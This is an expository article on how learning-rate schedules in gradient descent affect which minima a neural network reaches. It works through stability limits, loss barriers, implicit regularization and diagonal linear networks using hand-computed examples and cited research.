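# When different learning-rate schedules lead the same network to different minima

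## Learning rates, minima and ways to tell two trained networks apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections. Each step measures the network's errors on example data, finds the change in the weights that would reduce those errors fastest, and moves the weights a little in that direction. The learning rate, or step size, determines how far they move. Practitioners rarely keep it constant, and usually raise and lower it during training according to a learning-rate schedule. The schedule controls how fast training goes. It can also influence which weights training ends with, because a large network can fit the same data with many different settings of its weights. When the final model depends on the route training took, as well as on the data, the loss and the architecture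 (the layout of the network's layers and connections), training is called path dependent.

### The update rule and the schedule

The loss L(w) is a single number that scores the errors of a network with weights w, and lower is better. Its gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

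wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇L(wₜ)

Here wₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, and ηₜ is the learning rate at that step. An exact gradient requires a pass over the whole training set, so practitioners almost always use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch Bₜ of examples:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇L(wₜ; Bₜ)

Momentum methods combine the current gradient with earlier ones, and adaptive methods such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight. Both then multiply the result by the learning rate ηₜ.

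If the steps shrink towards zero while their number grows to match, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow. The sum of the learning rates then acts as elapsed time, so a hundred steps at 0.01 and ten steps at 0.1 both cover one unit. A schedule changes only how fast the network moves along this curve. It can change which minimum the network reaches only because steps of finite size depart from the curve.

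Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, write a schedule as a base learning rate times a shape:

s(t) = α · φ(t/T)

The base rate α sets the overall scale, T is the total number of steps, and φ is a curve with values between 0 and 1. When people speak loosely of "the learning rate" of a run with a schedule, they usually mean α. The common shapes are simple:

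- Constant: φ = 1 throughout.
- Step: φ falls abruptly at preset points. One standard recipe for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, starts at 0.1 and divides the rate by ten at step 32,000 and again at step 48,000, out of about 63,000.
- Cosine: φ = (1 + cos πf)/2, where f is the completed fraction of the decay. The value is 0.85 after a quarter of the decay, 0.5 at the halfway point and 0 at the end.
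- Warmup plus decay: φ climbs in a straight line from near zero to 1 in the opening part of the run, then falls along a cosine or some other curve.

In a 1,000-step run with a peak learning rate of α = 0.1, 100 steps of warmup and then cosine decay, the learning rate is 0.05 at both step 50 and step 550, but the network is at very different stages of training.

### Minima, basins and the stability limit

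A minimum is a point in weight space from which no small move lowers the training loss. Large networks have many minima, often joined in continuous sets. This also happens in a two-layer network with one weight per layer and output w₂w₁x. If the network is trained to return the input x = 1 unchanged, with loss ½(w₂w₁ − 1)², every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum. These pairs include (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), which lie on a continuous curve of minima.

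A basin is a region of low loss whose points can be joined by straight lines without the loss rising. The curve of minima is not one basin. The midpoint between the minima (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) is (5.05, 5.05), where the loss is about 300. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the rise along the straight line between two equally good solutions can be arbitrarily large in any network whose last two layers allow this kind of rescaling. Curved paths of low loss also join vision networks that started from different random weights, while the straight line between them crosses high loss. Some papers use "minimum", "mode" and "basin" interchangeably, so a claim that two runs reached "different minima" may mean only that they stopped at different points of one basin.

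Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures how steeply the loss curves upward in the direction of greatest curvature. In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), even though the network computes the same function at both points. Sharpness therefore describes a location in weight space, and taken alone it is poor evidence about how a network will do on new data. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use the word in this strict sense in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, and they disclaim any link between sharpness and performance on new data.

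Sharpness matters here because of its relation to the step size. Cohen and colleagues start from a one-dimensional quadratic, f(x) = ½ax² + bx + c with a > 0, whose minimum is at x* = −b/a. The slope at x is ax + b, which equals a(x − x*). One step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − x*)

so every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive η and a means a < 2/η. At a = 2/η the point hops for ever between two positions on either side of the minimum. Above that value each hop is longer than the one before, and gradient descent moves away from the minimum unless it started exactly there.

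With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the direction with the highest curvature determines whether gradient descent can converge. With curvatures of 20 and 1 and η = 0.09, each step multiplies the distances from the minimum by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At η = 0.11 the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, and after ten steps the error in the high-curvature direction has grown sixfold. The stability limit is therefore a sharpness of 2/η. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the equivalent form, a largest workable learning rate of 2/λmax, where λmax is the sharpness. In the two-weight network, a learning rate of 0.1 puts the sharpness limit at 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), although the loss is zero at both.

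The formula assumes exact gradients, so noisy batches need a different analysis. Momentum also changes the limit, which Cohen and colleagues derive as 3.8/η for the classical (Polyak) form with the common setting of 0.9. The loss of a real network is only approximately quadratic near any given point, so the formula predicts that the weights will start to swing but not what happens once the swings are large. Under a schedule, the limit also changes from step to step. A cosine decay to zero raises it without bound, so the final steps exclude hardly any minimum, and any effect of the earlier large steps can persist only through where they left the weights.

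### What "worse" can mean

The simplest way one run can be worse than another is by having a higher training loss. But a run at half the learning rate covers half the training time (learning rate times steps) in the same number of steps, so a higher loss may only mean that it hasn't finished training.

Two runs can also reach the same training loss but differ in test loss, the loss on examples not used in training. This happens easily under interpolation, when a network fits every training example and the training loss is close to zero. Suppose a model with two weights must satisfy a single condition, w₁ + w₂ = 2. The solutions (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit perfectly, but on a new input for which the model's output is w₁, they predict 1, 2 and 5. Since the data are fitted equally well by all three, the training method determines which solution is reached. Its tendency to reach some of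 the equally good fits rather than others is called its implicit bias. If a schedule changes that bias, the change will not be visible in the training loss.

Finally, two networks can have equal scores on both training and test data and still treat individual inputs differently. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may fail on the same tenth of the inputs or on entirely separate tenths. A single performance number per model hides this difference, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Whether one of the two is worse then depends on which inputs matter, and replacing one with the other can introduce errors in answers that someone relied on, even if average accuracy is unchanged.

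### Measures for comparing two networks

The obvious comparison is the distance between the two weight vectors A and B,

‖A − B‖ = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

or their cosine similarity, A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Neither says much about what the networks do, because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Consider a network with two hidden neurons, f(x) = v₁ max(0, u₁x) + v₂ max(0, u₂x), and let u = (3, −1) and v = (2, 5). Swap the neurons, so that u = (−1, 3) and v = (5, 2). The sum has the same two terms in the other order, so the function is identical, but the weights have moved a distance of about 7. The average of the two weight vectors has u = (1, 1) and v = (3.5, 3.5). It outputs zero for every negative input, where both originals output −5x. A layer of 200 neurons has more than 10³⁷⁴ orderings, and each gives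 the same function.

Reordering neurons doesn't change a network's output, whatever activation function they use. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) lists two other changes that preserve the output for some activation functions: rescaling between layers, as in the two-weight network, and flipping signs.

The similarity of two trained networks' weights does not reliably show whether loss rises between them. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found simple networks with nearly perpendicular weights and no rise in loss between them, and deep networks with very similar weights and a clear rise. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, conclude that weight distance has no clear interpretation.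 Two of their ResNet-20 copies could be separated by more than half the distance covered in training, yet every network on the line between them reached full accuracy.

The loss barrier tests that line directly. In the form used by *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), it is

barrier(A, B) = max over α in [0, 1] of { L(αA + (1−α)B) − αL(A) − (1−α)L(B) }

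The barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss of any mixture of their weights exceeds the straight line between their two losses. A barrier near zero is the usual evidence that the networks share a basin. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures and treated a rise in error of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

Their formula instead subtracts the plain mean of the losses at the two ends. The two formulas agree when the ends have equal loss, but schedules often leave them unequal. If the loss climbs steadily from 0.1 at one network to 0.5 at the other, subtracting the mean gives a barrier of 0.2, while the formula above gives zero, which better describes a slope with no hump. The result can also depend on whether a study measures loss or accuracy along the line. Hepburn and colleagues report cases in which the loss barrier stayed small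 while the accuracy of the mixed networks dropped by up to 15%.

The barrier also depends on neuron order, as the two-neuron example shows, so researchers sometimes reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before measuring it. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced algorithms for this that removed the barrier between large, independently trained image classifiers but had little success with narrow ones. In *BUMP* (2026), Kiss, Muntag and colleagues still found large barriers after matching in ResNet-20, at both its normal width and double width. Two runs that share their initial weights begin with their neurons in matching positions, but the positions may no longer match once the runs separate.

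The other two measures look at behaviour. Disagreement is the share of N inputs on which the networks predict different classes:

D = (1/N) Σₙ [ f_A(xₙ) ≠ f_B(xₙ) ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the predictions differ and 0 otherwise. Accuracy constrains it. With error rates e_A and e_B, D cannot fall below |e_A − e_B| or exceed e_A + e_B, so the useful figure is where D lies within that range. Among heavily pruned copies of ResNet-20 with about 11% error, Frankle and colleagues counted some 1,100 differing test images out of a possible 2,200. For copies that had shared their first 1,000 steps, error was 8.5% and the count about 350 out of 1,700. Better accuracy alone would have lowered the count somewhat, but the fall from 50% to 21% of the maximum is a real convergence in behaviour. Low disagreement on an easy test set proves less, since unusual inputs tend to bring differences out.

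To compare what happens inside, one feeds both networks the same N inputs and records the activations of a chosen layer in a matrix R, one row per input. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each network groups the inputs. Form S = RRᵀ, whose entry Sᵢⱼ is large when inputs i and j produce similar activations, subtract the row and column averages to get S̃, do the same for the second network, and compute

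CKA = Σᵢⱼ S̃ᵢⱼ S̃′ᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ S̃ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ S̃′ᵢⱼ² )

The result ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the order of the neurons. Klabunde and colleagues caution against using it to infer how similar two networks' outputs are, or the reverse. Networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar activations, although a clear difference in outputs normally implies a difference in some layer.

### The question, and what experiments usually vary

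Consider two training runs with the same architecture, loss, initial weights and exact sequence of batches, including any random distortion of the images. One uses schedule s and the other uses schedule s′. Their final weights will almost always differ a little, which doesn't matter in itself. We want to know whether the runs end in different basins or behave differently, and whether one is worse in any of the ways above.

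Few published experiments change only the learning-rate schedule. Frankle and colleagues keep the initial weights and the schedule and change the data order and the image distortions, and *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment with independent data orders after a shared start. Kiss and colleagues change both the initial weights and the batch order. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, change the initial weights and obtain networks with similar accuracy but nearly perpendicular weights and quite different predictions. Hepburn and colleagues fix the randomness and give two copies of the network different training data. These studies show that separate basins exist and that modest changes can send training to one or another, but they don't measure how much the learning rate contributes.

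Naganuma and colleagues compare schedules by their median scores over many seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as initial weights and data order). In the final round, each leading schedule ran with ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders, for a hundred runs. That is the right design for finding out which schedule is better on average, but the median doesn't show whether two particular runs with the same seed ended in the same place. Comparing two runs that share a seed but use different schedules shows that the learning rate made the difference in that pair. But if a new seed alone would have moved the result just as far, the pair gives no reason to think the losing schedule is generally worse.

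## A loss with two minima, worked by hand

The smallest version of such a comparison has one weight, x, and no randomness. Take the loss

f(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.2x

Its slope is f′(x) = x³ − x + 0.2 and its curvature is f″(x) = 3x² − 1. The slope is zero at three points. Two are minima, one at x = 0.879 with a loss of −0.061 and a better one at x = −1.088 with a loss of −0.459. The third, at x = 0.209, is a local maximum between them.

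Two gradient descent runs start at x = 2. One takes a step with learning rate 0.4, then one with 0.1; the other uses the same two rates in reverse order. Both then continue at 0.1. The slope at x = 2 is 6.2, so a first step at 0.4 moves the weight by 2.48, to −0.48, past the hilltop. A first step at 0.1 moves it only to 1.38, where the slope is 1.45. The next step, at 0.4, moves it 0.58, about half the distance to the hilltop. The table also shows both schedules starting from x = −2.

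| Step | From 2, 0.4 first | From 2, 0.1 first | From −2, 0.4 first | From −2, 0.1 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | −2.000 | −2.000 |
| 1 | −0.480 | 1.380 | 0.320 | −1.420 |
| 2 | −0.537 | 0.801 | 0.329 | −0.923 |
| 3 | −0.595 | 0.810 | 0.338 | −0.956 |
| 5 | −0.711 | 0.825 | 0.359 | −1.008 |
| 10 | −0.943 | 0.850 | 0.422 | −1.067 |
| 20 | −1.078 | 0.872 | 0.592 | −1.087 |
| Limit | −1.088 | 0.879 | 0.879 | −1.088 |
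| Final loss | −0.459 | −0.061 | −0.061 | −0.459 |

From x = 2 the large first step leads to the better minimum, and from x = −2 it leads to the worse one. In both cases the step carries the weight from a steep outer slope over the hill to the valley on the far side. For a given learning rate, the size and direction of the step depend only on the slope where it starts, and that slope doesn't indicate how deep the far valley is.

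At a learning rate of 0.4, a minimum is stable if its curvature is below 5. The curvature is 1.32 at the right minimum and 2.55 at the left one, so a run could settle in either, and the stability limit from the previous section doesn't determine which. If anything, large steps are a disadvantage in this example, because the better minimum is the sharper one. A run with a constant learning rate between about 0.78 and 1.52 could settle only at the worse one.

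As the first step size grows, the run can switch from the right minimum to the left and back again. From x = 2, with every later step size at 0.1, a first step size of 0.28 keeps the run on the right and 0.3 sends it to the left. At 0.9, the first step lands at −3.58, where the slope is so steep that the next step moves the weight back to 0.63, and the run ends in the worse minimum, on the right. At 1.1 it diverges. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved a much stronger version of this for a slightly larger problem, writing a target number as the product of two vectors. With a constant step size and a starting point on the border between convergence and divergence, arbitrarily small changes to the start can lead to minima of any size and sharpness the step size allows, or to a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. They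 contrast this with the stable behaviour at smaller step sizes.

### The path of gradient flow

With infinitely small steps the two schedules would have ended in the same place. Gradient flow with a time-varying learning rate η(t) follows

dw/dt = −η(t) ∇L(w)

Now measure time by the accumulated learning rate, τ = ∫ η(t) dt. Since dτ = η(t) dt, the equation becomes

dw/dτ = −∇L(w)

and the schedule has dropped out. Betti, Gori and colleagues (2026), in *Least-time Gradient Flow*, put it as a division of labour in which the geometry of the loss fixes the path and the schedule fixes "only the clock along it". Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves the general statement, with a condition that matters in practice. Two positive schedules reach the same limit only if their accumulated learning rate is infinite. A cosine schedule that decays to zero has a finite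 total, so a run that uses it stops somewhere along the path, and a schedule with a smaller total stops earlier on the same path.

On a line, gradient flow also cannot pass a point where the slope is zero, so it ends at 0.879 from any start to the right of the hilltop and at −1.088 from any start to the left. Starting from x = 2, the flow reaches 1.13 at an accumulated learning rate of 0.5. The two gradient descent runs in the table reach the same accumulated learning rate after two steps, when they are at −0.54 and 0.80.

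The argument requires all the weights to share the same learning rate at each step. Adam scales each weight's step separately, so it can leave the path of gradient flow however small the steps are. Singh fitted low-rank models to four hyperspectral images and found that the distance between Adam's solutions and gradient descent's was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent solutions found with different step sizes.

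### What a finite step adds

The departure caused by one finite step follows from a Taylor expansion. Write g for the gradient and H for the Hessian at the current weights. Gradient flow starts with velocity −g, and its acceleration is Hg, because the gradient changes as the weights move. After a time η the flow has reached

w − ηg + (η²/2) Hg + terms of order η³

while gradient descent has gone straight to w − ηg. The difference is (η²/2) Hg, to leading order. At x = 2 the curvature is 11 and the slope 6.2, so for η = 0.01 the formula gives 0.0034, and the true gap is 0.0032. For η = 0.1 it gives 0.34 against a true gap of 0.22. For η = 0.4 it gives 5.5 against 1.7, and by then it is useless as an estimate, although it is right that the gap is large.

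These departures add up. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (Miyagawa, 2022) derives the total, to leading order, as the sum of (η²/2) Hg over all the steps taken, where each step under a schedule has its own learning rate. Halving the step size over a fixed training time doubles the number of steps but quarters the departure at each one, so the total halves. It disappears only in the limit of zero step size. In Miyagawa's experiment with a learning rate of 0.01, the total departure stayed within about 1% of the size of the weights, though at 0.1 it blew up. Most of the departure at 0.01 arose in the first 100 steps, when the loss surface is rough and the gradients are large, which is a reason to expect the early part of a schedule to matter more than the later part.

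The size of the total for real networks is less settled. In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) show that it depends on the curvature around the gradient flow path. They argue that this curvature favours a small total in networks with common activation functions. In their experiments on simple networks, gradient descent with conventional step sizes stayed close to gradient flow.

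The leading-order sum also leaves out how later training changes an early departure from the flow. Further steps shrink the departure in directions where the loss curves upward and enlarge it where the loss curves downward. In the run from x = 2 that began with a step of 0.1, the weight was 0.22 away from the flow after one step, but the gap later closed because both converged to the same isolated minimum. With a single weight, a departure changes where the run ends only if it carries the run over a hill to a different minimum. Along the continuous sets of minima in large networks, no curvature pulls a displaced run back, so small departures can survive to the end of training. For diagonal linear networks, a small type of network, their accumulated effect can be written exactly.

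### The modified loss

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, turn the departure into a statement about which minima gradient descent prefers. They look for a different gradient flow that passes through the points gradient descent actually visits. Add a correction ηc to the velocity. After a time η the corrected flow stands at

w − ηg + η² (c + ½Hg) + terms of order η³

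This matches the gradient-descent step up to second order if c = −½Hg. Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², the correction equals −¼∇‖g‖², and the corrected flow is ordinary gradient flow on the modified loss

L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4) ‖∇L(w)‖²

For moderate η, gradient descent with learning rate η therefore behaves as if the loss included a penalty on large gradients. The penalty grows with the learning rate, so a schedule changes its strength during training. Barrett and Dherin interpret a schedule that cycles between large and small rates as alternating between phases of regularisation and optimisation, and they expect the penalty to be most useful at the start of training.

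In the two-weight network of the previous section, with loss ½(w₂w₁ − 1)², different step sizes can lead to different minima with no barrier between them. Barrett and Dherin study the same kind of model. From one of their starting points, (2.8, 3.5), gradient flow ends near (0.46, 2.15), where the sharpness is 4.8. Gradient descent with a constant step of 0.05 ends near (0.52, 1.94), another point on the same curve of minima, where the sharpness is 4.0. Both minima fit perfectly and compute the same function, but the larger steps have moved the result towards the flatter part of the curve.

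Their evidence from real networks is mostly correlational. Five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits at larger learning rates had smaller gradient penalties and higher test accuracy, with each network measured at the point in training where its test accuracy peaked. As a stronger check, they added the penalty to the loss by hand, which raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, by more than 12%. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extends the derivation to SGD. If every epoch (one pass over the data) uses each example once, the average run follows a loss that penalises the squared gradient of each batch separately. The extension assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation.

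The modified loss can't explain the jump from x = 2 to the better minimum. In the one-weight example, its slope is f′(x)(1 + (η/2) f″(x)). The curvature never falls below −1, so at η = 0.4 the factor in brackets is at least 0.8. This factor changes only the speed of the flow, so the modified flow from x = 2 still ends at 0.879. Barrett and Dherin make the general point that minima of the original loss remain minima of the modified loss, so in the range of learning rates where the approximation holds, the penalty does not help a run escape from one.

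Escape needs steps outside that range. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich, 2022) describes a class of losses on which gradient descent from a random start almost always reaches the better of two minima with a large step, but has a real chance of ending in the worse one with a small step. In these losses the worse minimum is very sharp and the region around it slopes gently towards the better one, so gradient descent with a large step cannot settle in the worse minimum. In the one-weight loss above, the better minimum is the sharper one, so the guarantee does not apply. The paper also reports an escape in a real network. From a point deliberately chosen because small steps from it converged to a nearby minimum, large full-batch steps left that minimum and converged to another. This shows that such escapes can happen in a network,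 but because the point was chosen for the purpose, it is little evidence of how often they happen in ordinary training.

### When the order of the steps matters

The first two runs in the table used the same two early steps in opposite orders. On a quadratic loss with full gradients this could not have made any difference. As in the stability calculation of the previous section, each step multiplies the error w − w* by a fixed factor, which with many weights is the matrix I − ηH:

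wₙ − w* = (I − ηₙ₋₁H) ⋯ (I − η₁H)(I − η₀H)(w₀ − w*)

All the factors contain the same H, so they can be multiplied in any order. With a curvature of 1.3, steps of 0.4 and 0.1 leave 0.48 × 0.87 = 0.42 of the error whichever comes first. Altschuler and Parrilo (2026) note in *Stepsize Hedging* that this has been textbook knowledge since the 1950s, when David Young worked out the fastest step sizes for quadratics. Young's steps can diverge on a convex loss that isn't quadratic, where the order matters.

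A quadratic has constant curvature, so the effect of order has to come from the way curvature changes. Take two steps with learning rates a and b on the same loss, and compare with b first. The first-order terms agree, since both orders move by −(a + b)g. The second-order terms agree too, since both are abHg. The first disagreement is of third order, and for one weight it is

x(a first) − x(b first) ≈ −½ ab(a − b) f‴ (f′)²

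For a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 at x = 2, this gives −2.77. The only remaining term for this loss is fourth order and adds 1.43. The sum, −1.34, is the difference between −0.537 and 0.801 in the table.

The third-order effects of swapping neighbouring steps add up over a long schedule. Moving K small steps ahead of K large ones takes K² such swaps. If the steps shrink while the total training time stays fixed, K grows as 1/η, so K² effects of size η³ add up to a total proportional to η. The total departure from gradient flow shrinks at the same rate.

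With noisy gradients from random batches, the order of the steps can matter even on a quadratic, because later steps damp the noise from earlier ones, as *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I* (2023) points out. Suppose a run trains on batch A and then batch B, with gradients g_A and g_B. Swapping the learning rates a and b while keeping the batches in place changes the result by (a − b)(g_B − g_A). This is a first-order effect, because the batch that gets the larger step has more influence. Swapping the batches while using the same learning rate η for both has a second-order effect. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the difference as η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), which is zero when the two losses are the same.

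### Whether the loss needs more than one minimum

So far the worse result has always come from a loss with several minima. A strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with curvature bounded above zero everywhere) has a single minimum, so every schedule that converges ends there. Schedules can also all end at the same point when the loss has a flat valley of minima. In the earlier example with the single condition w₁ + w₂ = 2 and a squared loss, the gradient always points along (1, 1), so every schedule that converges from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1).

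Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, shows that schedules can still differ if training stops before it converges. The example is a linear model with two weights. Each input is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the correct output comes from some true pair of weights. The training set has three examples. With probability 3/4 it contains both inputs, one of them twice. Say (1, 0) appears twice, and let d₁ and d₂ be the errors in the two weights. Then

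training loss = ⅔d₁² + ⅓d₂²

test loss = ½d₁² + ½d₂²

The training and test losses are both zero at the true weights, but they differ elsewhere because the small sample overstates the importance of the first weight. If training stops when the training loss falls to a small value ε, the test loss is 0.75ε when all the remaining error is in d₁ and 1.5ε when it is all in d₂.

Gradient flow tends towards the bad case. It shrinks d₁ at rate 4/3 and d₂ at rate 2/3, so by the time it stops, the first weight is nearly right and most of the error is in the second. A large initial step leaves the error in the first weight instead. With Nakkiran's choice of learning rate, which comes to 1.5 here, one step multiplies d₁ by −1 and d₂ by 0. The second weight is then exactly right, while the first is as far from its target as before, but on the other side. More steps of this size would only flip d₁ back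 and forth. Dropping to a tiny learning rate then shrinks d₁ until training stops.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), and training starts at (0, 0) and stops at a training loss of 0.01. Using a tiny learning rate throughout gives a test loss of 0.0146, and taking a large step followed by tiny ones gives 0.0075. In the remaining quarter of cases, all three examples are the same, so training changes only one weight and both schedules end at the same point.

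The result depends on stopping early, because both runs would reach the true weights and have zero test loss if they continued forever. Stopping at a training loss of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 makes the ratio of the two test losses almost exactly 2, but shrinks the gap between them to 0.000075. Nakkiran defends the set-up by arguing that classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, cannot reach the lowest possible loss, so their training always stops at some small positive value. The result does not depend on the noise of SGD, and *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) also obtains a benefit from large learning rates in a convex problem using plain gradient descent.

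The example has only one basin, which Nakkiran lists as a limitation. Real networks have many, and there is evidence that a high initial learning rate influences which one a run enters. The result also depends on how the sample is distorted. The large step helps because the direction with the highest curvature on the training set has less weight in the test loss. If the input (1, 0) were more than twice as common as (0, 1) in the test distribution, error left in d₁ would add more to the test loss than error left in d₂, and the schedule with the large first step would do worse.

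## Diagonal linear networks: a formula for the accumulated effect of step sizes

In the two-weight network, larger steps changed where training ended on a curve of minima, but every point on that curve computed the same function. A diagonal linear network is only slightly more complicated, but its minima compute different functions, so the step sizes can change its predictions on new data. It is also simple enough to work out exactly how the steps add up. In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for the final solution that includes every learning rate in the schedule.

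### Regression with more unknowns than data

The task is linear regression. There are n training examples, each with d input features, and the model predicts the output as a weighted sum of the features, with coefficients β₁ to β_d. The loss is

L(β) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (⟨β, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)²

where ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ is the prediction for example i and yᵢ is the correct output. When d is larger than n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit every example exactly. Even and colleagues generate the data from a rule that uses only a few of the features, so the solution that does well on new data is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. A classical way to find it is to take the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, Σ|βᵢ|.

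Gradient descent applied directly to the coefficients β, starting from β = 0, reaches the same solution under every schedule that converges, because β remains a weighted sum of the input vectors and the only exact fit of this form is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Random batches and momentum don't change this. For a single training example with features (1, 2) and output 2, the exact fits satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Gradient descent on β reaches (0.4, 0.8) at any step size that converges, whereas the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 1).

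A diagonal linear network writes each coefficient as a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. In vector form this is β = u ⊙ v, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. It amounts to a two-layer network in which each feature has its own hidden neuron and there is no activation function. Training starts with every uᵢ at √2·α and every vᵢ at zero, so β starts at zero however large α is. Writing gᵢ for the gradient of L with respect to βᵢ, one step of gradient descent is

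uᵢ ← uᵢ − η gᵢ vᵢ

vᵢ ← vᵢ − η gᵢ uᵢ

A coefficient with small weights therefore moves slowly and speeds up as it grows. This gives the features with the largest gradients a head start they don't have in the plain parametrisation.

### What gradient flow chooses

Under gradient flow, uᵢ² − vᵢ² keeps its starting value of 2α² for the whole of training. This ties each coefficient to Gᵢ, the gradient accumulated over training, with each moment weighted by the learning rate:

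βᵢ = −α² sinh(2Gᵢ)

The vector G is a weighted sum of the inputs, as β was before, but sinh stretches its large entries far more than its small ones. In the example with features (1, 2), the two coefficients are α² sinh(c) and α² sinh(2c), with c set to fit the data. With α = 1 the result is (0.38, 0.81), close to the plain solution. With α = 0.1 it is (0.069, 0.965), and as α shrinks further it approaches the sparse solution (0, 1).

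For any number of features, gradient flow ends at the exact fit that minimises

ψ_α(β) = ½ Σᵢ [ βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/αᵢ²) − √(βᵢ² + αᵢ⁴) + αᵢ² ]

where αᵢ is the starting scale for coefficient i. For large α this function is proportional to the sum of squares, and for small α it behaves like ln(1/α) Σ|βᵢ|, the ℓ1 norm times a constant. A small start costs training time. According to *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025), the time needed to reach the minimum-ℓ1 fit grows like ln(1/α). *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) gives a similar result for diagonal networks with more layers, where a modified ℓ1 norm takes the place of the ordinary one.

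### The effective initialisation

A finite step changes uᵢ² − vᵢ². Inserting the two updates makes the cross terms cancel, and what remains is

new (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) = (1 − (ηgᵢ)²) · (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)

So each step usually shrinks the quantity that gradient flow preserves, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the gradient at that step. The theorem of Even and colleagues turns this into a description of the final solution. For any sequence of learning rates ηₖ, if training converges to an exact fit, that fit is the one that minimises

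D(β, β̃₀)

where D is the Bregman divergence of ψ, with α replaced by

α∞² = α² ⊙ exp( −Σₖ q(ηₖ ∇L(βₖ)) ), with q(x) = −ln|1 − x²|

The Bregman divergence is the height of ψ at β above its tangent plane at the reference point β̃₀. If that point is zero, D is just ψ. Even and colleagues treat β̃₀ as a small perturbation term. Without it, by the theorem, gradient descent ends where gradient flow would have ended if it had started from α∞ instead of α. They call α∞ the effective initialisation. The sum runs over all training steps, and exp and q act on each coefficient separately. With random batches, the formula uses the gradient of the batch at each step.

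For small x, q(x) is close to x², so each term in the sum is roughly the squared learning rate times the squared gradient at that step. The previous section gave a similar η² sum as a leading-order estimate for networks in general. For diagonal linear networks, the sum with q is exact.

A three-step example with one coefficient shows how the sum depends on the schedule. It uses α = 0.1 and assumes that the coefficient's gradients are −2, −1 and −0.5. One schedule lowers the step size from 0.4 to 0.1, and the other raises it from 0.1 to 0.4.

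| Step | Gradient | Decaying η | ηg | 1 − (ηg)² | Rising η | ηg | 1 − (ηg)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.36 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.96 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.96 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.9975 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.96 |
| Product | | | | 0.345 | | | 0.885 |

The decaying schedule cuts α² for this coefficient from 0.01 to 0.0034, while the rising schedule cuts it only to 0.0088, although the step sizes add up to 0.7 in both. Nearly all the difference comes from the first step, when the gradient is largest. The approximation q(x) ≈ x² gives 0.12 for the sum under the rising schedule, which is correct to two digits. Under the decaying schedule it gives 0.68 instead of the true 1.06, because the approximation is inaccurate for x as large as 0.8.

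The formula is singular when ηg equals 1 or −1 for some coefficient. Either u + v or u − v then becomes and stays zero, and that coefficient can never again take one of the two signs. When |ηg| exceeds √2, q is negative and the step enlarges the effective initialisation.

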